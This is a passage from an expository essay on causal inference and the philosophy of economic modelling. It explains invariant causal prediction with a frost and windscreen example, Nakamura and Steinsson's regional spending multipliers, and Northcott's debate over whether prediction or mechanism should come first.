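The rate among cars with unscraped windscreens almost triples in the second winter because many more of them stand in the frost, so scraping alone fails the test. Frost passes alone, and it also passes together with scraping, because scraping makes no difference once we know whether there was frost. Frost is the only predictor in both passing sets, so the method selects it.

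Peters and colleagues mostly study outcomes that depend on their causes in a straight-line way. For environment e, they assume

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

where X is the predictors, γ* gives the effects of the direct causes and is zero for everything else, and ε is noise. The intercept μ, the effects γ* and the distribution of the noise have to be the same in every environment, and the noise has to be unrelated to the direct causes. In one version of the test, the researcher fits a single equation to all the data and checks whether its errors have the same average and the same spread in each environment.

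These assumptions rule out events that act directly on the outcome. If garages had given away antifreeze in the second winter, frost would have cracked fewer radiators than before, and even the correct set of predictors would have failed the test. A hidden variable that influences both the predictors and the outcome can also make the method unreliable, although Peters and colleagues extend it to some such cases. The researcher may divide one dataset into environments, for example by year, but not by anything the outcome affects. She doesn't need to know which predictors each environment changed, so the method is useful for natural experiments that nobody fully understands.

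If S* is the set of direct causes and Ŝ is the set that the method reports, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate of each test. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every predictor the method reports is a direct cause. The reason is simple. The method reports only predictors that are in every passing set, so if the correct set passes, nothing outside it can appear in the answer. The correct set fails by mistake at most 5% of the time.

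The method isn't guaranteed to find all the causes, and it often finds none. Suppose the second winter had the covers but no additional frost. The overall rate would be 28 in both winters, so the empty set would pass. That set contains no predictors, so the method would identify no causes. The covers would still have shown that scraping isn't a sufficient account, but without additional frost, the data wouldn't test whether frost matters. The method also identifies no causes if two thermometers record the same frost and each passes without the other, because the two sets have no predictor in common. A small sample has a similar effect, since wrong sets pass when there is too little data to reject them.

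An empty answer is therefore a sign that the data can't settle the question, not that the outcome has no causes. The guarantee also fits well with severe testing. Frost is included because every set without it failed. It would not have been enough for the sets with frost to pass, since passing is easy when there is little data.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with experiments in which biologists disabled genes. The activity of one gene varied more in the experiments than in undisturbed cells, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. After accounting for a second gene's activity, they found no significant difference between the two conditions. Under their method, the second gene would count as a cause unless some set without it also passed.

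The number of sets doubles with each additional predictor, from 4 for two predictors to over a billion for 30, so researchers can't test them all for a model with thousands of inputs. A relation that was the same in two winters may also change in a third. If no car in the town had antifreeze in either winter, we can't learn anything from the results about cars with antifreeze.

### Choosing between models of the economy

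Macroeconomists rarely find a natural experiment that matches the policy they want to judge. When the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in 2008, output fell, but the Fed was responding to the coming recession. *Identification in Macroeconomics* (Nakamura and Steinsson, 2017) describes how economists use narrower events to choose between models, then use the chosen models to think about policy.

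For example, researchers used random variation in when American households received stimulus cheques to estimate that households spent about a quarter of the money on non-durable goods within three months. In simple models, households can borrow and save freely and spread a windfall over the rest of their lives, so they should spend almost none of it that soon. Models in which some households can't borrow, or lack self-control, fit the evidence better.

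This conclusion doesn't depend on most of the models' other assumptions, such as how quickly prices adjust or what causes recessions. Nakamura and Steinsson contrast such evidence with raw correlations, like the one between house prices and consumer spending. A model's prediction for a raw correlation depends on almost all its assumptions, so comparing it with the data tests them together. The cheques mainly test the part that describes how households spend. Northcott saw the same advantage in testing parts of a weather model separately.

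A harder question is how much national output rises when the government spends an extra dollar. In earlier work, Nakamura and Steinsson compared states during national military build-ups, which increase spending much more in some states than in others because of where the arms factories are. They estimated that when spending in a state such as California rises by a dollar relative to one such as Illinois, its output rises by about $1.50 relative to the other state's.

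This doesn't mean a dollar of national spending raises national output by $1.50. Suppose a country has only these two states, and a build-up has one of two results, in billions of dollars.

| | California | Illinois | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra military spending | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Extra output if interest rates stay the same | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Extra output if higher interest rates cost each state 6 | 9 | −3 | 6 |

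In both cases, California gains 12 more than Illinois from 8 more in spending, so the regional estimate is 1.5. But each dollar of spending raises national output by $1.50 in the first case and only 50 cents in the second. Comparing the states removes anything that affects both equally, including the central bank's response and the taxes that pay for the build-up. This makes the regional estimate more credible, but it also leaves out effects that a government needs to know about.

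The estimate can still help to choose between models. Nakamura and Steinsson simulated regional military spending in several models, including a textbook model in which money has no effect on output and a textbook *New Keynesian* model, in which prices adjust slowly and monetary policy therefore affects output. Both textbook models predicted that a dollar of regional spending would raise relative output by less than a dollar. The evidence favoured models in which output responds more strongly to demand. In their example of such a model, national spending can have a large effect on output when interest rates are already at zero and the central bank doesn't raise them.

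Estimates from national data were less useful for this purpose, since most of the credible ones lie between 0.5 and 1, a range consistent with both kinds of textbook model. But the regional evidence doesn't identify a single correct model either, as Nakamura and Steinsson acknowledge. Two models could match the regional figure of 1.5 and still predict different effects of national spending. Any national figure therefore depends on the untested parts of whichever model the economist uses.

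Surprise announcements by the Federal Reserve have a similar limitation. Researchers can separate an announcement's effect from that of other news by measuring the change in interest rates in the 30 minutes around it. Yet Nakamura and Steinsson found that after a surprise increase in rates, professional forecasters expected more growth, apparently because they inferred that the Federal Reserve was optimistic about the economy. An expected increase would not give forecasters this new information, so the response to surprises probably understates how much ordinary monetary policy affects output.

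### Whether prediction or theory should come first

Northcott describes a dispute between people who put prediction first and people who put mechanisms first. Economists' practice supports those who put mechanisms first, because economists rely on theory when they extend a regional result to the national level.

The second group includes philosophers such as Tony Lawson, Jon Elster and Daniel Little, and, at least implicitly, many economists. They point out that outside events constantly disturb societies, that people change their behaviour in response to forecasts, and that too many variables matter for anyone to model them all. Predicting a particular case may depend on details that will never recur, whereas a mechanism can operate in many places. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Economists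 understand why this happens and expect to find it in many settings, even if the model accurately predicts behaviour in hardly any of them.

Northcott replies that understanding how a mechanism would work is not evidence that it is actually operating, and he points to the poor record of fundamentals models of elections.

That is a strong argument against accepting an untested mechanism, but defenders of mechanisms have a better case when parts are being tested. A modeller could change a weather model in countless ways and needs some reason to try one before another, as the ECMWF had when it linked entrainment to humidity. Researchers also need theory to decide where a result applies. Anyone applying the gritting estimate to another district has to know that the cars' tyres matter and their colour doesn't.

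On the first point, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Northcott accepts that theory suggests what to try, and says that further empirical work must then produce the causal hypotheses. He denies only that the theory deserves belief before that work succeeds. For example, a modeller can test an idea about humidity without first believing it.

The second point is harder for him, because he admits that predictive success is difficult to extend to new cases when the mechanism is unknown. Earlier spectrum auctions have made some later ones a little easier to design, but poll aggregators have to build a new model for each election, and one success doesn't guarantee another. Working case by case is laborious but possible when each new case can be tested. It can't help a government that has to decide how much to spend in a recession before seeing the result.

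Northcott could answer that theory doesn't remove the need for evidence here either. We know that tyres matter because people have tested them on ice, and an economic model that has failed tests in its original setting gives no reason to trust its predictions elsewhere. That is right, but it doesn't require putting prediction first, because laboratory experiments or narrow natural experiments can support a mechanism even if nobody has a model that predicts the whole economy well. Northcott himself accepts that controlled experiments elsewhere can warrant a causal claim.

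The philosophers of science Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski take a position between these views. According to a footnote in Northcott, they hold that even a model that only suggests hypotheses is indirectly explanatory to some degree. This is plausible when a researcher uses the model to work out what would follow from a mechanism, and so finds evidence she would not otherwise have looked for. If that evidence supports the mechanism, the model has contributed to the explanation.

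Northcott answers "Perhaps", and adds that the disagreement about priorities remains, because Kuorikoski and Ylikoski favour explanation over prediction. Conceding the point doesn't undermine his position. Before anyone had evidence about real preferences, Schelling's checkerboard may have improved people's understanding of how segregation could arise, but it didn't justify an explanation of any actual city.

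A more serious difficulty for putting prediction first has arisen since 2017. The ECMWF model that Northcott discussed had separate formulas that forecasters could restore one at a time. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy may now prefer a learned model such as GraphCast, which has no such formulas. Following Northcott's advice could therefore remove the parts that his proposal needs. Forecasters could use the learned model for forecasts and keep the physical one for causal tests, but they would then be keeping the physical model for what it can explain, even if it predicts less well.
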